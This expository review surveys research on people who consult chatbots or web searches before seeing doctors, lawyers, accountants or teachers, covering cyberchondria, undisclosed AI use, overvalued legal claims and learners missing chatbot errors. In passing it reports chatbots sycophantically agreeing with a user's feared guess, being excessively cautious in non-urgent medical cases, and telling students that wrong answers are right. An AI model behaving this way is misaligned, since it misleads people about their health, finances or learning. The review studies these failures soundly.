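Suppose Marta reads that numb fingers can be a sign of multiple sclerosis. She searches again, finds a page that says a trapped nerve is much more likely, and feels better. The next night her hand goes numb again, and she goes back to check whether the page was about people like her. Martino and colleagues describe this as a cycle in which the relief is real but short, and reinforces the searching. She learns to deal with doubt by searching, and every search can raise new doubts.

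People who find uncertainty hard to bear seem especially vulnerable. In Apostol, Trifu and colleagues' *Rumination as a Mediator Between Intolerance of Uncertainty and Online Health Anxiety* (2026), Romanian adults who tolerated uncertainty poorly scored higher on cyberchondria, and a tendency to dwell on problems statistically accounted for more than half of the link. But the study had only 96 participants, fewer than the 166 required by its own calculation, and because it measured everything at once, it cannot show which trait came first.

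Researchers usually measure cyberchondria with the Cyberchondria Severity Scale, a questionnaire that McElroy and Shevlin published in 2014. It covers compulsion (searching that disrupts other activities), distress, excessiveness, the need for reassurance, and mistrust of doctors. A high score is not a diagnosis. Vasiliu and Ciobanu (2025) explain in *Diagnosis and therapeutic challenges in the exploration of cyberchondria* that no current classification of mental disorders includes cyberchondria, and that researchers still disagree about how to define it. Cyberchondria overlaps with health anxiety (excessive worry about having or developing a serious illness) and with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

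*Conceptualizations of Cyberchondria and Relations to the Anxiety Spectrum* (Schenkel, Jungmann and colleagues, 2021) pooled seven studies with 3,069 participants to measure how closely cyberchondria tracks health anxiety. Apostol and colleagues give the meta-analytic correlation as 0.63, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives about 0.40, so differences in one account for roughly 40% of the differences in the other. The link is strong, but people can still have one without the other. Part of the correlation may also arise because the questionnaires for both ask about distress over health.

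Martino and colleagues report that longitudinal studies have found that searching and anxiety each increase the other, which the correlation alone does not show. People with more severe cyberchondria also go on to use more health care, including GPs, specialists and emergency departments. Apostol and colleagues report that this holds regardless of how anxious they initially were about their health. Doctors will therefore see these patients disproportionately often.

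### What treatment can do

The main treatment researchers have tried is cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking therapy that works on the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going, in this case the habit of checking for reassurance. Vasiliu and Ciobanu report that internet-delivered CBT had favourable results on the Cyberchondria Severity Scale, but they want larger studies to confirm this.

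Clinicians have more experience treating health anxiety itself. *Effectiveness and prediction of treatment adherence to guided internet-based cognitive behavioral therapy* followed 447 patients through a 12-week online course at a psychiatric clinic. By the end, 44% were in remission, although on average they had completed only seven of the twelve modules. The study had no control group, so some might have recovered without the course, and it mainly measured health anxiety rather than searching.

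For an ordinary consultation, the cycle matters more than the details of the therapy. A doctor who tells an anxious patient that she does not have multiple sclerosis may relieve her worry again, but only briefly. If he never learns that she searches the internet every night, he may think he has resolved it.

### How a chatbot differs from a page of links

These findings may not all apply to chatbots, which differ from search engines in ways that could change what people believe. There is evidence for some of these differences, while others are only plausible.

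| Feature | Search engine | Chatbot | Has anyone tested whether it matters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | Many pages, which may disagree | Usually one reply | Only indirectly. The Oxford trial compared chatbots with people's usual methods, mostly search, but did not isolate this feature. |
| Sources | Visible in the list of results | Often hidden, though some chatbots give links | Aadam and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis. |
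| Text | The same for every reader | Adapted to what the user typed | Aadam and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis. |
| Response to the user's own guess | No comment, but the results match the query | May agree | Partly. Zuo and colleagues showed that a guess shifts a chatbot's diagnosis, using simulated patients and no search engine. |

The hypotheses come from *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* (Aadam, Daahiye and colleagues, 2026), which compares searching the internet for health information with asking a chatbot. The paper points out that a chatbot's reply can seem direct, coherent and authoritative because it combines material into one fluent text.

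Someone who reads many pages can notice where the pages disagree, but is also more likely to come across alarming diagnoses such as a brain tumour. In White and Horvitz's records, people looked at an average of 29 pages in sessions that escalated and 16 in those that ended in a harmless explanation. A good chatbot reply would spare them most of that reading, but a bad one comes without other pages that might raise a doubt. In the Oxford trial, people named conditions better without a chatbot, which gives some reason for concern, at least about older models.

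White and Horvitz cite a 2007 survey in which 75% of Americans who searched for health information did not check basic signs of quality such as the source and date. Hiding the sources behind a chatbot's answer may therefore matter less than it seems to.

A web page about chest pain gives the same information to a woman of 25 and a man of 70, although their risks of a heart attack are very different. A chatbot can take age into account if the user mentions it. The danger is that a tailored reply feels like an examination, even when the user has left out the most important detail.

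A user's guess also shapes the results of an internet search. Someone who types "headache tumor" will get pages about tumours. But a chatbot can tell her that she is probably right, which a list of links never does. In 2005, Marta could have found plenty of pages about carpal tunnel syndrome, but she would still have had to decide for herself whether they described her hand.

### Do chatbots calm health anxiety or feed it?

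Aadam and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that no study had yet shown that chatbots cause cyberchondria, though they describe their literature search as focused but not exhaustive. They think chatbots could plausibly worsen it in people already prone to health anxiety.

They argue that because a chatbot answers at once and invites another question, a worried person can repeat the cycle many times in one sitting. The chatbot may also give different answers to the same question, which gives the person another reason to ask. Sycophancy could add to this if the chatbot agrees with a frightened user's worst guess. So could excessive caution, which ChatGPT Health showed in non-urgent cases.

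The opposite hypothesis is that chatbots calm people. Aadam and colleagues acknowledge that accessible health information reassures some users and helps them understand their condition. A chatbot could also avoid the fault that White and Horvitz found in search results, where rare illnesses took up far too much of the page. In 2009, they proposed that search engines should estimate how likely each illness was from the symptoms a person entered. A chatbot can attempt this by, for example, asking someone with a headache how old they are and how long it has lasted, and then explaining that a tumour is very unlikely.

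Both hypotheses could be true of different people, or of the same person at different times. Most people who ask about a headache once and get a sensible answer will probably feel better and stop asking. For someone who asks every night, the same answer may bring brief relief that keeps them asking. A researcher who measured anxiety only at the end of the conversation would record both as reassured, and would have to measure it again days later to tell them apart.

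## How often do patients consult a chatbot first, and do they tell the doctor?

The number of people who use AI for health is a poor guide to how many patients bring information from a chatbot to their doctor. In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese report a survey in which recent users of AI for health were about as likely to have asked about nutrition or exercise (59%) as about physical symptoms (58%). Someone who asks a chatbot how much protein to eat counts as a user, but a doctor is unlikely to have to deal with the answer.

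### Any health question, or a question before a visit

KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in late February and early March. It reported chatbot use for health in general separately from use connected with a doctor's visit.

| What people did in the past year | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Used AI for physical or mental health information | 32% |
| Used it for physical health | 29% |
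| Used it for help in deciding whether to seek care for a physical problem | 16% |
| Used it for physical health and later saw a doctor or other provider | about 17% |

The last figure, about 17% of all adults, is calculated from the 29% who had used AI for physical health and the 58% of those users who said they followed up with a doctor or other provider afterwards. It is probably the best estimate from these polls of how many Americans became AI-informed patients in a year. It is little more than half the headline figure, and it could be off by a few points because only 407 people in the sample had used AI for physical health.

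Raynes and Maese describe a larger survey, in which Gallup and the non-profit West Health questioned 5,660 American adults between October and December 2025. A quarter had used AI for health information or advice. Among those who had done so in the past 30 days, 59% said they used it for research before seeing a doctor. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) gives the exact wording, which was "I prefer to research on my own before seeing a doctor". People could choose this as one of their reasons for using AI, so the 59% may include some who never booked an appointment.

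These figures are probably already too low, because use is growing fast. In a second poll, from May, KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration*. But that total includes the protein questions, and OpenAI can't tell who goes on to visit a doctor.

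Some people may also use AI without counting it as AI use. In the Gallup survey, 55% of recent users had gotten health information from AI tools built into web searches, such as Google's AI summaries. A patient who read one of these summaries might honestly tell her doctor that she has never asked a chatbot.

### How many doctors notice

Almalki and AlMubarak surveyed 393 physicians in Saudi Arabia in January and February 2026. Of these, 262 (66.7%) had met a patient who used AI to look for health information within the past six months. Among those 262, 21% said patients brought them information from AI frequently or always, 55% said sometimes and 24% said rarely.

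Among the same 262 doctors, 79.4% agreed that they spent more time with a patient who brought such information, and 65.7% agreed that patients' use of AI made their clinical decisions harder. Still, about three quarters said they discussed the information with the patient. Of all 393 doctors, 40.5% thought AI tools were good for the doctor-patient relationship and 29.2% disagreed.

The doctors responded to a prewritten statement that they spent more time, and nobody timed the visits. People are often readier to agree with such a statement than to volunteer the same view.

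The bigger problem is that Almalki and AlMubarak used a convenience sample, which means they recruited whichever doctors were easy to reach. They sent the questionnaire out on WhatsApp, Telegram, LinkedIn and X, and asked doctors to pass it on. They don't know how many doctors saw the invitation and ignored it, so they could not calculate a response rate. A doctor who has recently argued with a patient about ChatGPT has more reason to respond than one who has never met an AI-informed patient. Four in ten respondents worked in the Eastern region, where both researchers are based.

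The study gives a minimum sample size of about 383 doctors for a margin of error of five percentage points, but that calculation assumes random selection. In a convenience sample the error can be much larger, and recruiting more doctors in the same way would not reduce it. The survey is good evidence that many Saudi doctors now meet these patients, but the true national share may be well above or below 66.7%.

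Like the earlier surveys about internet searches, it also misses the patients who kept quiet.

### Why patients keep quiet

*Generative AI use before medical visits* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,044 adults in Poland, conducted in March and April. Of these, 519 said they had used AI before a medical visit. In that group, 82.5% said they had not told their physician about it and 11.9% said they had. The rest did not remember or thought the question did not apply to them.

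The 428 people who answered no could choose several reasons:

- 87.9% were afraid that the doctor would react badly.
- 72.7% did not want to undermine the doctor's authority.
- 30.4% said the doctor had not asked.
- 29.2% did not think it was important.
- 16.4% said there was no time.

In earlier research, patients gave much the same reasons for hiding their web searches. The fear may often be unnecessary, since most of the Saudi doctors said they were willing to discuss what patients had found. Of all the Polish respondents, 71.8% thought doctors should ask about AI use.

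Wójcik and colleagues warn against reading 82.5% as the share of patients who conceal their AI use from the doctor, because the survey never confirmed that a visit took place. A woman who asked a chatbot about a rash, felt reassured and cancelled her appointment could truthfully say she hadn't told a doctor. The questions also weren't tied to a single illness, so she might have answered one with the rash in mind and another thinking of last year's back pain.

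However, cancelled visits do not seem to explain the result. Among the 284 people who said a chatbot's answer had never led them to give up a visit, 82.7% had not told a doctor, almost exactly the same share. Some of them may still have been waiting for their appointment.

The sample is also unusual because Wójcik and colleagues recruited mainly through Instagram, starting with the first author's account, which was mostly about AI. Of the respondents, 67% were aged 18 to 44, compared with about 42% of Polish adults.

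The questionnaire offered a fixed list of reasons in a fixed order, which may have influenced the answers. People may also have given answers they thought were proper. None of the 1,044 respondents said they would trust an AI suggestion over a doctor who contradicted it, yet 49.5% of those who had used AI for health had questioned a doctor's diagnosis or recommendations after using it.

Two other surveys had similar results. Alateeq, Alruhaimi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed people in Saudi Arabia who had used AI for health, again recruiting through social media. Of the 383 who answered the question about telling their physician, 66.3% had not done so. In the United States, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* reports that 19.2% of adolescents and young adults had asked a chatbot for mental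 health advice, and that 63.3% of these had told nobody, including friends and family. Use was more common (27.7%) among those who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health, which means many of these young people had an opportunity to mention it.

Most people who consult a chatbot first probably do not tell their doctor. The exact share will remain unknown until someone asks patients as they leave a consultation.

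### The answer arrives without its source

As with web searches, patients who don't mention the chatbot may still repeat what it told them. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* (Alemdar, Çolak and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with 20 patients at a clinic in Türkiye who had been diagnosed with cancer within the past six months and had used a chatbot since. Some told their doctors they had used one. Others worried that the doctor would belittle them or think them disrespectful, so they brought up what they had learned without saying where it came from.

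The worry had some basis. When one man with stomach cancer showed a doctor what he had found, the doctor, by his account, threw the paper down in front of him and said that ChatGPT should examine him. Another patient's doctor responded well and said he used such tools himself when necessary.

Alemdar and colleagues point out that a doctor who doesn't know the source will find it harder to recognise and correct mistakes. If Marta had only asked, "Could it be the nerve in my wrist?", her doctor would have heard a sensible question, perhaps one she had picked up from a colleague. He could have answered it fully without learning that she had several more paragraphs from the chatbot at home, including advice about splints.

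What patients learn from a chatbot before seeing a doctor can also be true and very serious. A 42-year-old woman uploaded her biopsy report to a chatbot because she could not understand the medical terms. She learned from it that she had breast cancer, and then made her doctor's appointment. Many people may be in a similar position, though usually with less at stake. In KFF's March poll, 28% of those who had used AI for health said a major reason was that they had received test results before they could discuss them with a provider.

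Twenty interviews cannot establish how common this is. They may also understate it, because the interviewer was a cancer specialist who treated some of the participants, and patients who hide their chatbot use from doctors might have hidden it in the interview too.

### Learning from a chatbot or relying on it

Doctors tend to remember the patients who say they used a chatbot. For *Barriers and Facilitators to Physician-Patient Communication in Chinese Tertiary Hospitals*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and six patient relations coordinators, who handle complaints and disputes, between April and July 2025. The physicians distinguished patients who used AI to understand their condition from those who used its advice to challenge professional judgement or as a substitute for it.

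The physicians liked patients who used AI to learn. One said that most information from AI was at least accurate, and that he would rather patients consulted it than the search engine Baidu or their neighbours. Bobby Mukkamala, the president of the American Medical Association, also welcomes patients whose research with AI has given them "more evolved questions than they used to have" (Swenson and Sanders, 2026, *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance*).

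Other patients do bring up the chatbot's advice, which can wear doctors out. A cardiologist told Shi and colleagues that more and more patients arrive with recommendations from DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. He tries to stay open-minded and goes through the evidence with them to decide whose advice is better. But he sometimes spends longer explaining why the recommendations don't suit the patient than discussing the treatment. American doctors have similar complaints. Becker's Hospital Review quotes Jason Goldman, an internist in Florida, whose patients sometimes respond to his recommendation by saying they will ask AI. His reaction is "Then why are you here?" Some of his patients have used chatbot conversations to justify stopping cholesterol medication.

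Stopping a necessary drug is dangerous, so a doctor has to address it however the patient behaves. In less clear cases, the doctors' distinction depends mostly on the patient's behavior. Marta, who announced a diagnosis and asked for a splint, would probably count as having replaced the doctor with the chatbot, even if she was right. A patient who politely asks two questions and accepts the answers may go home with a false belief that never came up.

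Doctors who are short of time find it harder to look past a patient's manner. One physician in the Chinese study had 50 patients to see in a morning. With that schedule, a patient who wants to compare evidence is a burden even when her evidence is good.

### Visits that do not take place

Some people take a chatbot's advice and never reach the doctor at all. Three surveys asked about this, though each asked a different question.

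| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raynes and Maese | US adults who had used AI for health in the past 30 days | Skipping a visit in that period because of the AI's information or advice | 14% |
| Wójcik and colleagues | Polish adults who had used AI before a medical visit | Ever having given up a visit because the AI suggested they did not need one | 27.7% |
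| Alateeq and colleagues | Saudi adults who had used AI for health | Postponing a visit because the AI had reassured them | 22.3% |

The American figure is the most reliable of the three, because Gallup recruits its panel at random. It covers only a month, so the share over a year could be much higher. West Health extrapolates it to roughly 14 million adults, but the percentage is safer to use. The extrapolation is hard to reconcile with West Health's own estimate that 66 million adults have used AI for health, since 14% of 66 million is about 9 million.

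Among people in Poland who gave a definite answer, 48.9% of men and 22.7% of women had given up a visit.

Chatbots also lead people to see a doctor. In the Polish survey, 52.2% said they had booked a visit sooner after using AI, nearly twice the share who had decided against one. Some people may have done both on different occasions. In Saudi Arabia, people most often reported being advised to see a doctor soon (32.8%), ahead of managing the problem at home (27.5%).

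None of the surveys showed whether the missed visits were necessary. Rakesia Wilson, an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70 hours a week, told Swenson and Sanders that she uses chatbots to decide whether a complaint justifies taking time off for an appointment. If a chatbot's answer leads her to skip the visit and she only has a cold, she loses nothing and the doctor can see someone else, but if she has something worse, the chatbot has falsely reassured her.

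### How many of the beliefs were false?

These surveys counted people and visits but did not check whether patients' beliefs turned out to be correct, so they cannot show how often chatbots mislead patients. Hutnyan wrote in September 2026 that researchers still knew "next to nothing" about patients who use AI on their own.

The surveys do not measure how often people believe false answers from chatbots. In the Gallup survey, 11% of recent users said that AI had given them health advice they believed was unsafe, but this counts only people who noticed a problem, or thought they did. Anyone who had accepted a false answer would not have reported it. People's confidence is no better as a guide. In KFF's May poll, 69% of those who used AI for health at least monthly, and 51% of everyone else, were confident that they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot,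 but participants in the Oxford trial could barely do so.

The Saudi physicians reported what worried them and did not count errors either. Incorrect self-diagnosis was the risk they chose most often from a list, but only 29.8% chose it. The list went to all 393 doctors, including those who had met no AI-informed patients.

A doctor who checks only the chatbot-derived beliefs that patients tell him about learns little about how common false ones are. Suppose that 100 of his patients have consulted a chatbot and 12 mention it, about the same share as in the Polish survey. He finds that six of the 12 believe something false, but he knows nothing about the other 88. The share of all 100 with a false belief could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the 88 has one, to 94%, if they all do. He can't apply the rate among the 12 to the rest, because patients may be more likely to mention the chatbot when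 it disagrees with the doctor or when they are especially sure that it is right.

Doctors would still discover some of the false beliefs among the 88. A doctor who asks Marta which fingers go numb may find that the trouble is at her elbow and explain why a wrist splint won't help. He has then corrected a belief without knowing that a chatbot shaped it, so nobody will count it as a chatbot-shaped belief. He will miss other beliefs altogether. Marta could nod at everything he says about her elbow, then go home and put the splint back on.

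## What do lawyers, accountants, teachers and librarians see?

Most research on people who ask a chatbot before seeing a professional is about patients. There is less evidence on legal clients and taxpayers, and companies that sell software paid for much of it. The evidence on students is better than the medical evidence in one way, because researchers can plant a false explanation in a chatbot's replies and observe how students respond.

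### Clients who have already asked about their case

JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes the first large study of how people in the UK use chatbots for legal problems. JUSTICE, a legal charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, surveyed 3,287 people from December 2025 to January 2026. They recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. Of the 1,428 who had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had asked a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26% among those aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64. People who answer online surveys for money are probably more comfortable with chatbots than most, so the national figure may have been lower.

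The researchers also invited the 233 to share their conversations, and 77 did. People most often asked about their rights and options in everyday disputes over faulty goods, deposits or dismissal. Many wanted help drafting a letter or complaint. One person, contacted by a bailiff about council tax, asked for a script to read on the phone. Another pasted an email from their lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language".

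Some people used the chatbot to check up on their lawyer. One client thought it "very unprofessional" that her solicitor had used Google Maps to verify a building's height, an example also cited in Legal Futures' *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support*. Someone else described a possible medical negligence claim and asked whether the chatbot agreed with their assessment. That question invites sycophancy, just as Marta's question about carpal tunnel syndrome does.

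Only 6% of the chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone. Chatbot users drew on an average of 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else, but fewer of them had sought a solicitor's advice (33.9% compared with 44.6%). That is about 79 chatbot users and 533 others, so roughly one in eight of the people who went to a solicitor had also used a chatbot, though some of them will have done so only afterwards.

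Chatbot users were somewhat more likely than others to go to a legal helpline or to Citizens Advice, a charity that gives free advice. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) mentions anecdotal reports that such services are struggling with the volume of AI-generated documents people bring. Claims in the county courts of England and Wales rose by 30% between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2025. JUSTICE points out that this doesn't show AI caused the rise, since the courts were also recovering from Covid.

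JUSTICE has not yet studied the quality of the chatbots' replies, so this research does not show how many of the 233 came away with a false belief.

A case from a university law clinic shows how hard that would be to count. Evans (2026), in *AI as a Legal Advisor*, describes a client of the Sussex clinic whom she calls Sharron. Most clients want the clinic to explain their rights, but Sharron already knew hers, in a complicated area of family law, and wanted to know how strong her case would be in court. She had not considered mediation. The supervising solicitor said that most solicitors advise clients to settle and treat court as a last resort.

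Sharron may have been right about every rule she had learned, but she wrongly thought that because she could go to court, court was her only option. A lawyer who checked her statements against the law would not have found this mistake. Evans thought Sharron had clearly used AI but does not describe the conversation. The chatbot may not have mentioned mediation, or Sharron may have skipped that part of its answer.

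The clinic now gets fewer enquiries, and more of them are complex. Evans suspects that people take the simpler questions to a chatbot. If so, some of them presumably get a correct answer and never need the clinic, which then sees only the harder cases and those the chatbot got wrong.

### Why chatbots overrate a client's claim

Axios' *AI legal advice is driving lawyers bananas* quotes Dave Jochnowitz, a partner at an American law firm, who says that ChatGPT is telling clients "You got a killer case". Lawyers told Axios that chatbots miss the full context, the law that applies and the history of similar cases.

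The law that applies depends first on where the client is. Suppose Marta reads in a chatbot's answer that her employer needs a fair reason to dismiss her. In Britain that is true of most employees who have been in the job long enough. In nearly every American state, an employer can dismiss someone without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is not an illegal one such as discrimination. If Marta never said where she lives, the chatbot may have accurately described another country's law.

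Missing facts are harder to spot. Marta might not mention a form she signed on her first day agreeing to take disputes to private arbitration, because she has forgotten it or doesn't know it matters. She also can't tell the chatbot what her supervisor wrote in the accident book. A chatbot gets only one side of a dispute, and even an honest client leaves out most of the other side. A lawyer expects to hear the opponent's side eventually and asks about it in advance.

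These omissions lead to overvalued claims. A simple estimate of what a lawsuit is worth is

value = chance of winning × amount won − costs

Suppose Marta sues over unpaid wages. She would receive $60,000 if she won and would spend $15,000 either way. If the chatbot's enthusiasm has led her to think her chance of winning is 80%, the claim looks worth $33,000. Her lawyer has read the time sheets and puts the chance at 30%, which makes the claim worth $3,000. When the employer offers $10,000 to settle, Marta is insulted, while her lawyer thinks the offer is generous, even though they may agree on every point of law.

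The lawyer then has difficulty bringing the estimate down. S. Randall Hood, a personal injury lawyer in South Carolina, told Axios that the gap between the chatbot's picture and his own "makes people not believe what you're saying". Allan Ritchie, a lawyer in Canada, had a similar problem twice in one week. *When Clients Bring Their Own AI* (Ritchie, 2026) describes a client who pasted Ritchie's legal advice into the free version of ChatGPT and came back to ask about all the issues it had raised. Ritchie thought that explaining why they did not help would probably waste his time. The client had also put confidential advice into a service that does not keep it confidential, which is a separate risk.

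These lawyers are not neutral. Axios reports that law firms also worry about AI's effect on their billable hours, and a client may reasonably wonder whether a lawyer who recommends a quick settlement has the client's interests in mind. These lawyers are also unlikely to hear from people with good claims who dropped them because a chatbot wrongly said they were hopeless.

### Accountants whose advice the client has checked

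The most detailed figures on tax come from two British surveys of 500 people each. Dext, which sells bookkeeping software, surveyed accountants and bookkeepers and published the results in December 2025. Ravical, which sells AI software to accountancy firms, surveyed senior people at such firms and published its results in October.

| What the accountants reported | Dext | Ravical |
|---|---|---|
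| Clients using AI to question their advice | 72% ("challenge") | 39% ("validate or challenge") |
| Having had to correct AI advice or errors | 95% | More than half, and a further 20% "frequently" asked to step in |

The Dext figures in the table come from *Are businesses expecting too much of AI?* (2026) by ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales. The Ravical figures come from City AM's *Most businesses use ChatGPT before consulting their accountant*. Ravical's category in the first row is broader because it includes clients who only wanted confirmation, yet its percentage is little more than half of Dext's. Two surveys of the same profession a couple of months apart should not differ that much unless the wording or the choice of respondents strongly affects the results.

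Some of the other figures have changed as publications repeated them. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that 93% of Dext's respondents spend up to ten hours a month correcting AI errors, including 44% who spend three hours. ICAEW says that 93% of those who had corrected errors spend ten hours. City AM reports Ravical's main finding as 64% of businesses asking a chatbot before they ask their accountant, but Ravical surveyed accountancy firms. Accountants, like doctors, can only guess how many clients asked a chatbot without telling them.

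Dext also found that half of its respondents knew of businesses that had lost money through wrong or misleading AI advice, according to CFOtech UK's *ChatGPT tax advice already costing UK firms, say accountants* (2025). The losses included overpaid tax, missed allowances and fines. The figure is a share of respondents, and the share of businesses that lost money could be much lower. An accountant with 80 clients counts if only one of them lost money, and several accountants may have heard about the same business.

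Both companies had a commercial interest in the results. In Dext's *UK businesses losing money to ChatGPT-style tax and financial advice, accountants warn*, a vice president of the company contrasts general-purpose chatbots with "specialist tools built for accounting and bookkeeping", which is what Dext sells. Ravical's chief executive told City AM that the real value now lies in combining AI with professional judgement. In Dext's UK survey, 77% of accountants had seen more clients using public AI tools, compared with 76% in its Canadian survey, *Canadian businesses losing money to ChatGPT-style tax and financial advice, accountants warn*. The problem may be the same size in both countries, or the questionnaire may draw similar answers wherever Dext sends it.

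Independent evidence is scarce. Shibu (2026), in *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes*, reports a study at Loyola University Chicago in which chatbots got a simple tax question wrong two-thirds of the time. The result supports the accountants' complaints about chatbots but does not show what clients went on to believe.

The mistakes Dext mentions are ordinary ones in VAT, payroll and expenses, and many probably resemble the legal errors. For example, a self-employed courier might ask whether he can deduct the cost of running his van, and the chatbot says yes. That is right for business journeys, but he didn't mention that he also drives his children to school in the van. AAT Comment's *Should accountants be worried about AI this tax season?* cites a survey by TaxFix, another company in the tax business, in which accountants' most common concern was incomplete advice (73%),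 ahead of poor handling of nuance (62%) and a lack of UK-specific information (52%).

Some clients' checks with AI are useful. *4 ways AI can help with your tax return*, from the British consumer organisation Which?, describes a 73-year-old man who used AI to help with his daughter's complicated taxes in several countries. The answers showed which option left her better off, and he could corroborate them with some of the financial advice he already had. Another person in the article has ChatGPT look for errors in his accountant's finished assessment. Accountants do make errors, so a client who "challenges" their advice is sometimes right, but neither Dext nor Ravical appears to have asked how often.

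### How many learners notice that the tutor is wrong

*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to showing a false belief as it forms. The researchers built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the lesson's topics. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and asked the chatbot whatever they liked. They could check its answers in an online textbook or with a search engine. They could also report a problem by pressing a button under any reply, and the researchers paid them a small bonus for doing so.

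According to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), learners had on average about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. Learners who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, while those whose chatbot made no errors got 60% to 66% of the same problems right.

Not all of this very large gap can be attributed to lasting false beliefs. Learners had the chatbot available during the practice problems, so some may have copied a wrong answer without absorbing it. The study was also a quasi-experiment without full random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. However, Li, Song and colleagues report that undetected errors harmed learning outcomes and learners' confidence in their own ability.

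Their interviews help explain why so few people noticed. Some learners checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew, a sensible rule for an expert but of little use to a beginner. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better. People who trusted it less reported more of its errors. Practice scores dropped more for women and for those who knew little about the subject beforehand. Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots were less likely to report an error.

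Warning students that there is an error may not be enough. In coursework that counted towards their marks, 211 second-year students at King's College London had to find the false information in an answer from ChatGPT-3.5. Dang and Nguyen's *Student Attitudes and Skills in a World of AI Hallucinations* reports that about 20% succeeded. One sentence in the paper says that 20% failed, but the rest of it and the companion study, *Distinguishing Fact from Fiction*, give 20% as the success rate. Academically stronger students did better.

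Engineering students at Duke University did far better than either group. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 of them four physics solutions from GPT-5.1, two right and two wrong, and asked whether each was correct. The students rejected the wrong solutions 92% of the time. They also rejected the correct ones 21% of the time, so some of their success came from being suspicious of the solutions in general. Students who used AI more often tended to judge less accurately, although four questions and 38 people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

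The most likely explanation for the difference is that the Duke students had already studied the subject, or were studying it, and only had to give a verdict. The learners in the statistics study had to question new material while trying to understand it. The problems also differed in difficulty, so the percentages are hard to compare directly.

When a chatbot's mistakes are its own rather than planted, wrong replies may not be the main cause of students' wrong answers. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analyses 315 conversations that students had with ChatGPT during quizzes. Students followed incorrect advice to a wrong answer in 13 conversations, and followed correct advice but still got the answer wrong in 66. Participants in the Oxford medical trial also lost a good deal of accuracy between the chatbot's reply and their own conclusion.

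### The mistakes that a pupil cannot see

Some false explanations are much easier to notice than others. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examines feedback that a language model wrote on statistics exams. The model mentioned birds and fishes in its feedback on a question about who owned dogs or cats. A student would find this confusing but would know something had gone wrong. In eight other cases, the model confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order (such as small, medium and large), with nominal ones, whose categories have none (such as red, green and blue). That explanation reads well, and a student who does not yet know the difference will learn it wrong.

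Students also have trouble noticing when feedback calls a wrong answer right. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites earlier research in which such feedback harmed students because they found these errors harder to spot. The student already believed the answer, so the feedback gives them no reason to check it again. *EduWild* (2026) catalogues the failures of chatbots that teachers had set up for their own classes. It illustrates a missed error with a student who writes that 7 × 8 = 54 and is told that this is exactly right. It finds that these chatbots failed to follow the teacher's instructions more often than they gave incorrect content.

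Chatbots can often miss errors in a real classroom. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026), children learning Scratch, a visual programming language, shared their screens with Google's chatbot and talked to it. The researchers classified 1,170 of its replies. It missed a mistake in 31.7% of them and correctly identified one in 12.9%.

An adult who reads a chatbot's replies before a pupil sees them can prevent most of these false beliefs. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors checked every message that LearnLM, a Google model for education, drafted for British pupils. They approved 76.4% of the drafts with minimal changes or none, and the pupils learned at least as much as those who worked with a human tutor alone. Few children who ask a chatbot about their homework at home have anyone to check its replies.

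### What teachers report

Surveys of teachers are less informative than the experiments. *Do AI Guardrails Go Far Enough for Students?* reports a survey of 760 American school educators commissioned by Arkansas State University, which offers online degrees in education. Of those surveyed, 72% said they had intervened after students received inaccurate AI output, and 44% said malfunctions or misleading output had harmed learning. The university calls the study nonscientific and says it does not represent all teachers.

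An intervention could mean correcting a firmly held misconception about evolution, or telling a pupil who had already noticed that the date was wrong to try again. The consequence that teachers named most often was confusion or frustration among students (44%). This suggests that many interventions involved errors students had noticed, since a pupil who has unknowingly learned the wrong definition of an ordinal variable has no reason to be frustrated.

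Teachers were correcting false beliefs from the internet before chatbots, and they still are. In a survey for the online school company K12, reported by the news service The Center Square, 67% of teachers had corrected something that students picked up from YouTube, TikTok or similar platforms. The question was different, so the two figures do not show which source misleads students more. Still, they are a reason for teachers not to assume that a false claim they hear in class came from a chatbot.

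Teachers also see little of their students' AI use. Michigan Public's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026) describes an Ipsos poll in which a little more than half of teachers said that students did not use AI in class at all. Much of the use, and presumably much of the misunderstanding, takes place at home.

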